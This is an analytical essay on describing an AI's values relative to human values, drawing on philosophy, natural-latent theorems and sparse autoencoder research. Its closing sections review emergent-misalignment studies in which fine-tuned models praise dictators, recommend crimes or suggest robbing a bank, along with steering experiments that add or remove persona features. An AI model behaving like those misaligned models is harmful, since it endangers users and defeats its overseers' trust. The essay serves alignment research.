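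Every value on Schwartz's list had an equivalent among the 3,307, but few of the human frameworks examined included values such as "logical coherence". Step 3 of the defence would therefore make logical coherence an added value. But people do care about coherent reasoning, even though they seldom name it when a psychologist asks about the guiding principles of their lives. This addition therefore reflects what the inventories cover more than any difference between Claude and humans.

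The study also used "value" more broadly than the defence needs, counting any consideration that seemed to guide a response, including means to an end. Huang and colleagues make no claim about the model's internal workings. Some of the values came from the users. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, its response showed the same value about a fifth of the time.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* and derived dimensions from the differences between models. They combined 33 models with 21 prompts that steered them towards particular values, which gave 693 "subjects", and analysed the responses with a method closely related to factor analysis. The analysis produced five dimensions: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Risk-taking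 included a taste for change and adventure.

Ye and colleagues report that this list suits language models better than Schwartz's does, but the evidence is weak. On one measure of fit, where 1 is perfect, their list scored 0.68, against 0.56 for four of Schwartz's values and 0.23 for ten. Schwartz and Cieciuch ask for at least 0.90 on that measure. On a second measure, the new list did slightly worse than both of Schwartz's. It predicted which of two models was safer with 87% accuracy, against 81% and 74% for the other two, but the margins of error overlap. The new list also had an advantage over Schwartz's because it was built from half of the measurements and tested on the other half. And because the 21 prompts specified what the models should value, the dimensions may partly describe the prompts.

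### Values for which humans have no row

A list of human values is better for finding what an AI lacks than what it has gained. An auditor can check whether the AI responds to each item, but an added value is by definition not on the list. If Anyone Builds It describes an AI that wants 200 things, none of them humanlike. It might care about a nonhuman kind of symmetry, and about code that uses memory elegantly, because training once rewarded such code as a means to something else. An auditor using Schwartz's 19 values would record 19 omissions and might conclude that the AI wanted nothing. The lists drawn from language models are only a partial remedy, since they consist of English words that other language models chose. If a value has no English name, this method will miss it or give it the name of the most similar human value.

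The obvious solution, adding a row for whatever else the AI wants, can change the AI's weights on the human rows, as the approval-seeking assistant showed. That assistant wants only x, the good a user gets during the conversation. Even if everyone agrees that the human list has one item, the total good p, the assistant keeps its weight on p if the new row is q, the leaning towards early good, but loses it if the new row is x.

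A statistician might choose the new row to be uncorrelated with p. If x and the later good y vary independently and equally from one user to the next, the assistant's weight on p is a half. If y has nine times the variance of x, the weight falls to a tenth. This method would reduce the assistant's concern for its users whenever their later lives became harder to predict, even though its goal had not changed.

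A longer human list avoids the problem only if it describes outcomes completely, as x and y do in the example. A complete list settles the AI's weights, but humans care about every row of it, so nothing the AI wants can count as an addition. Step 3 therefore requires the list to be complete for omissions to be definite, but incomplete for additions to be possible.

The defence does provide a standard, because human concerns make it a fault to prefer a silent sufferer to one who groans, whatever words we use for the fault. It also lets us say what an AI has added or omitted relative to a list that people have agreed on for some purpose. The person with the coffee robot can name the four things that matter and make the true and useful complaint that the robot ignores one of them. But a second person who divided the same concerns differently could describe the same fault as an addition, and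 we could not show from human concerns alone that either of them was wrong.

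## Whether the world supplies a shared list of concepts

We cannot use human concerns to choose between "the AI neglects later good" and "the AI is impatient", because people have both ideas. But one of these descriptions may follow a division that exists in the world regardless of who describes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* traces this idea to Plato, who compared defining things well to carving at the natural joints. If values have such divisions, an AI with its own concepts could find them too, and it would then share a list of concepts with humans without anyone having agreed on one.

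### Grue emeralds

Nelson Goodman showed that evidence alone does not favour ordinary concepts over strange ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains his argument with a gem expert who has examined many emeralds before some future time t and found them all green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. The emeralds the expert examined are therefore all grue as well as green, so they support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined after t will be green if the first claim is true and blue if the second is.

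Goodman introduced a second word, "bleen", to answer the objection that "grue" refers to a date and "green" does not. "Bleen" covers blue things examined before t and green things not examined by then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so in that person's language "green" is the word that refers to a date. The features of the approval-seeking assistant have the same symmetry, since we can define p and q from x and y, or x and y from p and q.

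Goodman concluded that the choice depends on habit. "Green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", meaning that people have used it, or other words for the same things, in many more past predictions. This test would exclude the double-counting features m and n, which nobody has used to make predictions. But it would not exclude x − y, since people often use someone's impatience to predict what that person will do. Entrenchment also depends on one community's past predictions, and an AI may have its own history of predictions.

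Goodman's rule would not help here even if humans and AIs shared that history, because it applies only to hypotheses that conflict. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" conflict because they predict different colors for emeralds examined after t. "This AI neglects later good" and "this AI is impatient" always predict the same behavior, so neither can override the other.

### Lewis's natural properties

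David Lewis wanted a distinction between properties that does not depend on habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that he counted any set of actual or possible objects as a property, however odd the set. Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. He wrote, "Properties carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well". He therefore picked out a small group of *natural* properties that account for real resemblances and causal powers. Being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. People who use "natural" in this way usually hold that being charged would still be the more natural property if intelligent life had never existed.

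Lewis expected physics to discover the perfectly natural properties. He ranked other properties by how long and complex their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Defining "the good a person gets" in terms of physics would take a very long chain of definitions, if it can be done at all. That chain would be enough to define the total p. Defining x or y would also take a clause about when the conversation ends, and defining x − y would take x, y and a subtraction. So p is the most natural, x and y tie for second, and x − y is the least natural.

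This seems to count against calling the AI impatient. But two features are enough to describe the outcomes in the example, and the tie gives us two equally natural pairs. If we choose p and x, the AI has replaced p, the user's total good, with x. If we choose p and y, the AI values p − y, so it cares about the total but has an added dislike of later good. To say that it simply omits y, we need the pair x and y, which leaves out p, the most natural feature.

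Lewis's account may not even provide this ranking. Theodore Sider raised the worry that "green" and "grue" both need infinitely long definitions in terms of physics, which would make them equally natural. The same could be true of x and x − y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an "entirely open question" whether length of definition measures naturalness. Some philosophers hold that goodness is itself perfectly natural, which might put p on the list directly, but the AI's weight on p would still depend on which other feature was listed with it. Other philosophers think the idea of naturalness projects human interests onto the world, in which case a list based on it would depend on those interests too.

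### Hidden variables that different minds share

A newer proposal is based on what minds need for prediction rather than on definitions. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that the world can be summarized compactly in certain ways, and that very different minds will arrive at roughly the same summaries. The standard example is a gas in a box. *The Plan* (2025), a research update by Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell, explains that each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so even a superintelligence would soon lose track of everything except the quantities that stay the same, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to base their predictions on these quantities.

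In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove theorems about when such agreement is guaranteed. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. They would accept the same bets, even though Bob's network may have no part that looks like a die.

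Let X₁ and X₂ be two observable parts of the environment, such as two batches of rolls. Alice and Bob agree on where one part ends and the other begins, and they make the same predictions about them, though they may disagree about everything else. Each agent's model contains a latent variable, Λ, which the agent does not observe directly. The theorems use two conditions that a latent variable can meet.

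*Mediation* means that once you know Λ, knowing one part doesn't help you predict the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

*Redundancy* means that you can work out Λ from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A *natural latent* is a variable that meets two conditions, at least approximately. It mediates between the parts of a system, which means the parts are independent once you know it, as the rolls of a die are once you know the die's bias. It is also redundant across the parts, which means you can learn it from any of them, as you can learn a bicycle's colour from any small patch of a picture of it. Temperature is a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium. You can estimate it very precisely from either chunk, and once you know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk don't help you predict those in the other.

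### A mediator determines whatever is redundant

Theorem 1 concerns two latent variables, Λ and Λ′, that may come from different models. If Λ mediates between the parts and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′.

The exact version has a short proof. Since Λ′ is redundant, it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Once the value of Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these two quantities are also always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if neither varies. (If two people draw cards from separate decks and are certain to match, each deck must contain only one kind of card.) So Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

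Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams that also cover approximate cases. They measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the mediation condition fails by ε bits and each redundancy condition by δ bits, then someone who knows Λ has at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

In the worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is almost redundant, because the batches nearly always have the same majority.

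The exceptions come mostly from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so only about 6% of the possible biases are close enough to one half to leave real uncertainty, roughly one bit each. That suggests an average uncertainty of 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in Carol's first batch.

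The majority is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the two batches. Even if you know that both batches had more heads than tails, learning that the first had 900 heads makes you expect about 900 in the second.

### When translation is guaranteed

Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, but she does not know which latent variable Bob uses. By Theorem 2, if both variables mediate between X₁ and X₂, she has this guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

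One direction follows immediately from Theorem 1. If Alice's variable is natural, it is redundant. Bob's variable mediates, so it determines hers.

For the other direction, suppose that Alice has the guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since it mediates trivially because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well. Her variable is thus redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

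The theorem has to assume that Alice's variable mediates. Otherwise her variable could be a constant such as 7, which is a function of anything Bob might use but explains nothing.

If Bob's variable is also natural, each variable determines the other, and the two differ only in how they label the same information, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, meaning every other mediator contains its information. Wentworth and Lorell think this may explain why different minds converge on the same concepts, since a system that can pass on only a little information will tend to pass on the smallest summary that works. They also point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have narrowed down what a word could mean. These are reasons to expect convergence, but the theorems do not prove it.

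### What this settles about a missing concern

The theorems let us state some complaints about an AI's values more precisely. Suppose the owners of a lake care about how polluted it is. A water sample from either end is enough to tell us the pollution level, and once we know that level, neither sample helps us predict the other. The pollution level is then a natural latent for the two samples.

An AI that manages the lake's fishery may have no separate concept of pollution. But suppose it makes the same predictions about the samples as the owners do, and some variable in its model mediates between the samples. By Theorem 2, that variable determines the level of pollution. The AI then has the information it would need to care, so it makes sense to ask whether its goal depends on pollution. The question makes less sense for concepts that refer to nothing real, such as the happiness of ghosts.

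The argument also works in the other direction. If an AI cares about a natural latent that people have no word for, people who predict the same observations with a mediating variable have the information needed to represent it. They could in principle learn what the AI wants, even if they had never thought of the latent as a separate concept.

However, a model can have the information without isolating the concept. Bob can use the whole of X₁ as his latent variable, just as the AI could store an entire laboratory report on one sample without working out the pollution level. *The Plan* acknowledges that we learn much more from the theory of natural latents about what information a model must pass around than about how the model represents it.

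An AI also doesn't have to value what it can represent. The fishery's AI might represent the lake's pollution level exactly and use it only to forecast the catch. In the comments on *The Plan*, one reader distinguishes having concepts of human values from being able to point at those concepts, and argues that good outcomes require the latter.

### Too many concepts for one list

Theorem 2 identifies a natural latent only up to relabelling. This doesn't matter if the latent variable is a single number such as a temperature. But if it contains several numbers, we can relabel it by choosing different features.

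An AI running a sealed sauna might want as much heat energy in the air as possible, while the users care about the temperature. If we treat the air as a simple gas, its temperature is proportional to the energy per molecule. If the features are energy and the number of molecules, the users care about both, because the same energy spread over more molecules makes the room cooler. The AI cares only about energy, so it omits the number of molecules. If the features are temperature and the number of molecules, the users care only about temperature. The AI wants the product of the two to be as large as possible, so it has an added preference for more air. Physicists use both pairs of features. Each pair determines the other, so a natural latent that contains one also contains the other.

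A more promising approach is to look for natural latents in different parts of the world. According to *The Plan*, this can sometimes break a large summary into smaller pieces, as when an electronic circuit divides into separate wires and transistors. For the approval-seeking assistant, we might learn x, the good the user gets during the conversation, from any of several records of it, and y from any of several traces in the user's later life. No single stretch of time seems to contain x − y. This is the best argument that the assistant has omitted a value rather than added one.

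But the same approach can also pick out the total. Suppose the good is money, and all of it goes into one bank account. Two later statements would each show the user's total gain, x + y, but not x or y separately. The total is then a natural latent for the two statements. So x, y and x + y can each be a natural latent for some pair of observations, although any two of them are enough to describe the outcome. The assistant omits a value if we choose x and y, but has an added dislike of later good if we choose x + y and y. Lewis's ranking led to the same difficulty, because it also supplied more suitable concepts than a list of two features can hold.

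Related theories break summaries into smaller pieces but still leave a choice of what to record. *Condensation* reviews Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which has similar aims to Wentworth's. Eisenstat's theory gives separate latent variables to different groups of observations, so it can handle points on a map that form clusters within larger groups. One agent might record the centre of each group, g, and the centre of each cluster, c. Another might record g and the offset c − g. In an ideal case, the theory guarantees that agents agree on each concept taken *together with the broader concepts above it*. These two agents do, because anyone who knows g can convert c into c − g and back. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether to use a quantity or a difference, which is the choice we face with y and x − y.

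*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a division natural if its parts neither duplicate each other nor add anything new. The rule against duplication would count against the pair x and p, since p is the total and includes x. But p and q can be as independent of each other as x and y, like the rotated factors in the surveys of human values. The list on which the AI omits later good and the list on which it is impatient would then both meet this standard.

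### Concerns without a natural latent

Some related observations have no useful natural latent. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two nearby weather stations give the same rain reading on 90% of days. Apart from trivial facts, you cannot work out anything from one station's reading that you could also work out with certainty from the other's alone. So no exact natural latent can explain why the readings are related.

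The stations do have a mediator, since a hidden "true" weather that each station independently gets wrong on about 5.3% of days would account for all the agreement between them. But one station's reading leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the hidden weather, so this mediator is not redundant. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes two older measures of what a pair of variables have in common. Gács and Körner's measure uses the largest variable that can be computed from either one alone, while Wyner's uses the least information that explains how the two are related. The measures are equal only when the part that both variables share explains their whole relationship, which is also the condition for an exact natural latent.

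Many things people care about resemble the hidden weather. A patient's face and pulse may both give some evidence of pain, but neither is enough to tell whether a silent patient is suffering. So pain, though real, is not a natural latent for those two observations. The happiness of a friend who disappeared ten years ago is even further from anything the people who care about it can observe.

Whether something is a natural latent also depends on how we divide up the observations. A die's bias can be estimated well from 500 rolls but not from one, so it is approximately natural for two batches of 500 rolls but not for two single rolls. Likewise, one molecule reveals much less about the temperature of a gas than a chunk containing many molecules. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that human instruments and interests determine which chunks we consider, so agreement between minds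 trained on human data may reflect the human scale rather than divisions in nature. This objection doesn't affect the theorems, which take the division as given. It also matters less for values than for physics, since people mostly care about human-sized things. But the theorems' guarantee would not cover an AI that divided the world at a very different scale.

The guarantee also requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the parts. The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always small disagreements about the predictions. A very capable AI would presumably predict many things much better than people can, including how a user's life will go after a conversation. Theorem 2 then doesn't guarantee that the AI's concepts contain the human ones.

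Social concepts may be especially hard to share. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) suggests that the world helps stabilize people's concepts of natural kinds, because different people encounter the same physical things. It cites neural evidence that people's brain representations differ disproportionately on social concepts. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* points out that people on different continents have formed similar concepts without coordinating, but also that the boundaries of high-level concepts have repeatedly changed as inquiry advanced. If fairness or friendship means somewhat different things to different people, there may be no single latent variable for an AI to share with all of them.

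Another reader of *The Plan* objects that love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for humans but less so for AIs, because they depend on how the human mind is built. The theorems partly answer this, because they apply however a mind is built. If a person's letters and visits each revealed whether that person loved someone, and love explained the whole link between the letters and the visits, then the theorems would cover love. Any AI that predicted both as people do, and had a variable that explained the whole link, would have information about love. But people also write warm letters out of duty and visit for an inheritance, so neither reliably reveals love. Love is probably at best an approximate natural latent for such evidence, and the looser the approximation, the less the theorems guarantee about what the AI can represent.

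## Whether the AI's own internals supply the list

The last candidate for a privileged list comes from counting an AI's values by its internal mechanisms. This might distinguish between two AIs that make exactly the same choices but compute them differently. An AI adds a value if a separate internal feature drives its behaviour towards something humans do not value. It omits a value if it has no feature for something humans care about, or has one that never affects its choices.

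Suppose one version of the approval-seeking assistant has a unit for x, the good a user gets during the conversation, and another for y, the good that comes later. It scores each reply by multiplying x by 1 and y by 0, then adding the results. A second version has units for p = x + y and q = x − y, and it multiplies each by ½ before adding. Both versions give every reply the score x, but under the proposed rule the first omits later good, while the second has an added preference for early good over later good.

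That verdict assumes the units are the features. Anyone who can read p and q in the second version can also calculate y as (p − q)/2. If y rises while x stays the same, p rises, q falls by the same amount, and the score does not change. The second version therefore also contains a record of later good that never affects its choices, which the rule counts as an omission. To get a single answer, we need to know which quantities inside a network are its features.

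### Directions in a network's activations

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and revises the list layer by layer before predicting what comes next. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 768 activations for each piece of text at each layer. A single number may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for *directions*, which are fixed proportions in which many numbers change together. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1 that represents a feature, then h · v measures how much of that feature is present.

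One way to find a direction is to compare prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, write 50 pairs of prompts that differ in a trait such as politeness, and take the average difference in activations as v. To test it, they add a multiple of v while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

If v controls politeness, a positive α should make the answers more polite and a negative α less polite. Researchers can also remove the feature by subtracting however much of it is present, which gives h − (h · v)v.

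These tests can show that a direction affects behaviour, but not that it is the only direction for the concept. For small changes, adding αv to the activations changes the output by roughly αJv, where J is a matrix describing how the output responds to each activation. If another direction v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ works as well as v. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared directions from two methods, for five traits in two models. Some pairs were nearly perpendicular, and one pair pointed in largely opposite ways (a cosine of −0.54), yet the resulting answers differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations on every trait. Two directions can also seem equivalent because neither has much effect, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the algebra. But both suggest that we cannot tell from a successful steering experiment which direction the model itself uses.

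### Sparse autoencoders

Comparing prompts finds only the concepts that someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that produces a whole list of candidates. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₘaₘ

The directions a₁ to aₘ are the same for every text, while the amounts f₁ to fₘ vary and are mostly zero. Training adjusts the directions until the sums come close to the original activations. In the common "TopK" version, the autoencoder keeps the k largest amounts and sets the rest to zero.

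Sparsity could settle the choice between the pair x and y and the pair p and q. Suppose most users gain something either during the conversation or afterwards, but seldom both. Describing a typical user then takes one non-zero number with x and y but two with p and q, so a sparse autoencoder would favour x and y. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem that states this idea precisely. The theorem assumes that every activation combines at most k features and that different combinations always give different activations. If the data are also varied enough, only one dictionary fits them, apart from the order and scale of its entries.

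However, this answer depends on the users as well as the assistant. If most users either gained equally at both times or later lost exactly what they had gained early, p and q would be the sparser pair. The same assistant would go from omitting a value to adding one because its users had changed.

### One network, many dictionaries

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature splits into smaller ones). They examined eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

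To test for completeness, the researchers moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then reproduced the activations better, the new entry carried information that the smaller dictionary had lacked. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of these unmatched entries responded to the phrase "make sure". An auditor with only the smaller dictionary might wrongly conclude that GPT-2 had no feature for this phrase. An auditor could make the same mistake about a value and conclude that an AI omits it when it is missing only from the dictionary.

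Leask and colleagues tested whether the entries in a dictionary of 49,152 could be broken into smaller parts by training a second autoencoder on the entries' directions. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts it found were often easy to interpret, but they explained only about 55% of the variation in the directions.

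Compound entries arise because training for sparsity favours describing each input with fewer entries. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one. If people care about blue things and an AI does not, the AI has one omission under the smaller dictionary and three under the larger, one for each blue shape. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

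Even at a fixed size, the dictionary depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. The two dictionaries shared 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B (about 131,000 entries each) and 42% for the smaller Pythia 160M (about 33,000 entries each). Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and many of the unshared features had clear interpretations.

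Later studies are more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Deleting some of the stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Song and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different runs on a language model, where 1 would be a perfect match.

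But feature stability depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compared three seeds on a model with 512 activations. About 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder could use 64 at a time, 56% when it could use 128, and only 3% when it could use 256. Describing 512 numbers with 256 features is not very sparse, and most of the features in that dictionary rarely or never fired. Still, nothing in the model itself determines how sparse the right description is. The uniqueness theorem helps only after someone has chosen a dictionary size and a value of k.

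The unstable features are particularly relevant to values. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these features did not reappear individually in every run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. To see how this could happen, they built artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. Runs with different seeds recovered the plane but with different axes within it, just as one person might describe the assistant with x and y and another with p and q. A network's internals can therefore determine which group of concerns the network represents without determining how to divide that group into separate concerns.

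Looking at whole mechanisms instead of single features does not remove the problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Two different step-by-step explanations passed the standard causal test perfectly, and each fitted the same network in several places. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that in large models it is also hard to tell whether a mechanism produces a behaviour alone or is one of several that do. If deleting a feature changes nothing, the feature may be irrelevant, or another mechanism may have taken over.

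### Whether different networks agree

If very different networks all used the same features, the choice of features would look less arbitrary. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike inside as they grow, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), tested it by measuring whether models place similar data points close together. They suggested that the networks were converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This resembles the idea behind natural latents, but it comes from measurements of real networks.

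*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) retested the claim, correcting for the high similarity scores that large models can get by chance. The trend towards agreement on overall geometry then largely disappeared, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. Larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove a trend in overall geometry because of how it handles the best match among many layers. They consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for some convergence "overwhelming", but reports no consensus on what the networks are converging towards.

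Even with complete agreement of this kind, we could not tell whether the assistant omits later good or is impatient. If each user is a point on a graph of x and y, redrawing the graph with p and q multiplies every distance by √2, so every user keeps the same nearest neighbours. Two networks could therefore match perfectly on which users are alike even if one had units for x and y and the other had units for p and q.

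### A model that turns harmful

*Emergent misalignment* is the best-studied real case in which researchers can ask whether a model gained or lost something. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how models trained this way praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. In the original experiment, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would give such answers.

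Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on incorrect car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and added each one to the original model to see whether its answers became harmful.

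The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

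Nadaf supports this account with a different model, Qwen2.5-14B. He ran the unmodified model on the same answers twice, first with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless, then with one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small group of directions that was much the same for four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the unmodified model produced a rate of up to 45.4%. Random directions had no such effect. This is strong evidence that the structure existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but it comes from a single model, and removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

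### A persona gained or a restraint lost?

"Restraint" could mean the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The evidence is mostly against the loss of that restraint. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that emergently misaligned models can still refuse direct harmful requests. Safety training may offer some protection, though. When Wang and colleagues rewarded models for bad answers instead of showing them examples, the models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it.

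The lost restraint could also be the model's usual character as a helpful assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, uses the same autoencoder to find which features had become less active. The largest fall was in a feature that responds to clear, practical explanations and is most active where the assistant's reply begins. Strengthening it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models.

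*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports increases and decreases of both kinds in four open models. The misaligned models were trained on subtly harmful medical advice. The following table gives some of the results.

| Model | Change to its activations | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, aligned | Add "harmful jailbreak persona" | 0% | 62.1% |
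| Gemma 2 9B, misaligned | Subtract "megalomaniacal declarations" | 27.5% | About 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, misaligned | Add "polite uncertainty markers" | 27.5% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misaligned | Add "assistant role-claims" | 22.9% | 1.7% |

The choice of features mattered, since randomly chosen ones almost never made an aligned model harmful. But researchers could repair the same Gemma model either by removing something it had gained or by restoring something it had lost, so a successful repair does not show which change caused the harm.

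For example, suppose an AI gives harmful answers whenever its villainous character is stronger than its helpful one. At first the villain has strength 1 and the helper 3. Fine-tuning changes these to 4 and 2, so the AI starts giving harmful answers. Subtracting 3 from the villain stops the harmful answers, and so does adding 3 to the helper, raising it to 5. But restoring the helper to its original strength of 3 would not be enough. To find out how much of the harm comes from the helper's loss of strength, researchers would have to restore exactly the strength it lost and change nothing else. In the experiments, they usually choose how much to add or subtract for other reasons, such as keeping the answers coherent.

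*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) comes close to this test. It fine-tunes a large Llama model on risky financial advice, which raises the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowers its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an honesty direction from the original model raises the honesty score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method. The model then scores higher on honesty than it did before fine-tuning, but more than a fifth of its answers are still misaligned, so a loss of honesty cannot fully explain the misalignment.

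OpenAI's follow-up is the best evidence that gains and losses play different roles. Weakening the helpful features in the original model usually did little to make it harmful, while the persona features could make a model more or less harmful. The follow-up therefore calls the persona features "active drivers" and the helpful ones "protective features". Weakening the main assistant feature made answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical" rather than malicious. Losing the assistant's character seems to let another take over, and how much harm results depends on which character that is.

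The features were there before fine-tuning, so it would still be misleading to say that the model simply gained a persona. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role. In their experiments, training on human-written web pages that strongly activated the harmful features, such as stories about villains, did not reliably make models misaligned. Training on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did, producing misaligned answers in up to 10.8% of cases. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code, which also suggests that the helpful character was still in the model.

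The method also partly determines what counts as a "gain" or a "loss", because subtracting αv from a model's activations is the same as adding α(−v). Nadaf's directions come from the reckless speaker minus the cautious one, so adding them makes the model both more reckless and less cautious, and the experiment cannot separate the two. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) places a model's character on a single line according to how closely it resembles the usual assistant. On that line, moving away from the assistant is the same change as moving towards other characters. A sparse autoencoder avoids some of this ambiguity because its features cannot have negative activations, so "villain" and "helper" can be separate features. But that separation is a property of the autoencoder, and another dictionary might divide the same activations differently.

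Harmful fine-tuning may also neither add nor remove values. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that it damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. The paper proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in the voices of various characters. If the assistant still became harmful, this would show that the harmful behavior does not require a collapse of that ability. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the question of why narrow fine-tuning has such broad effects "remains open".

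### A feature may not be a value

The mechanism rule also assumes that the AI values any feature that drives its behaviour. But a person who hears a burglar alarm may call the police, and turning up the alarm would make the call more likely, even though the person does not value alarms. The alarm affects their behaviour by changing what they believe about the house. A direction in a network may likewise affect behaviour by changing what the network represents as true.

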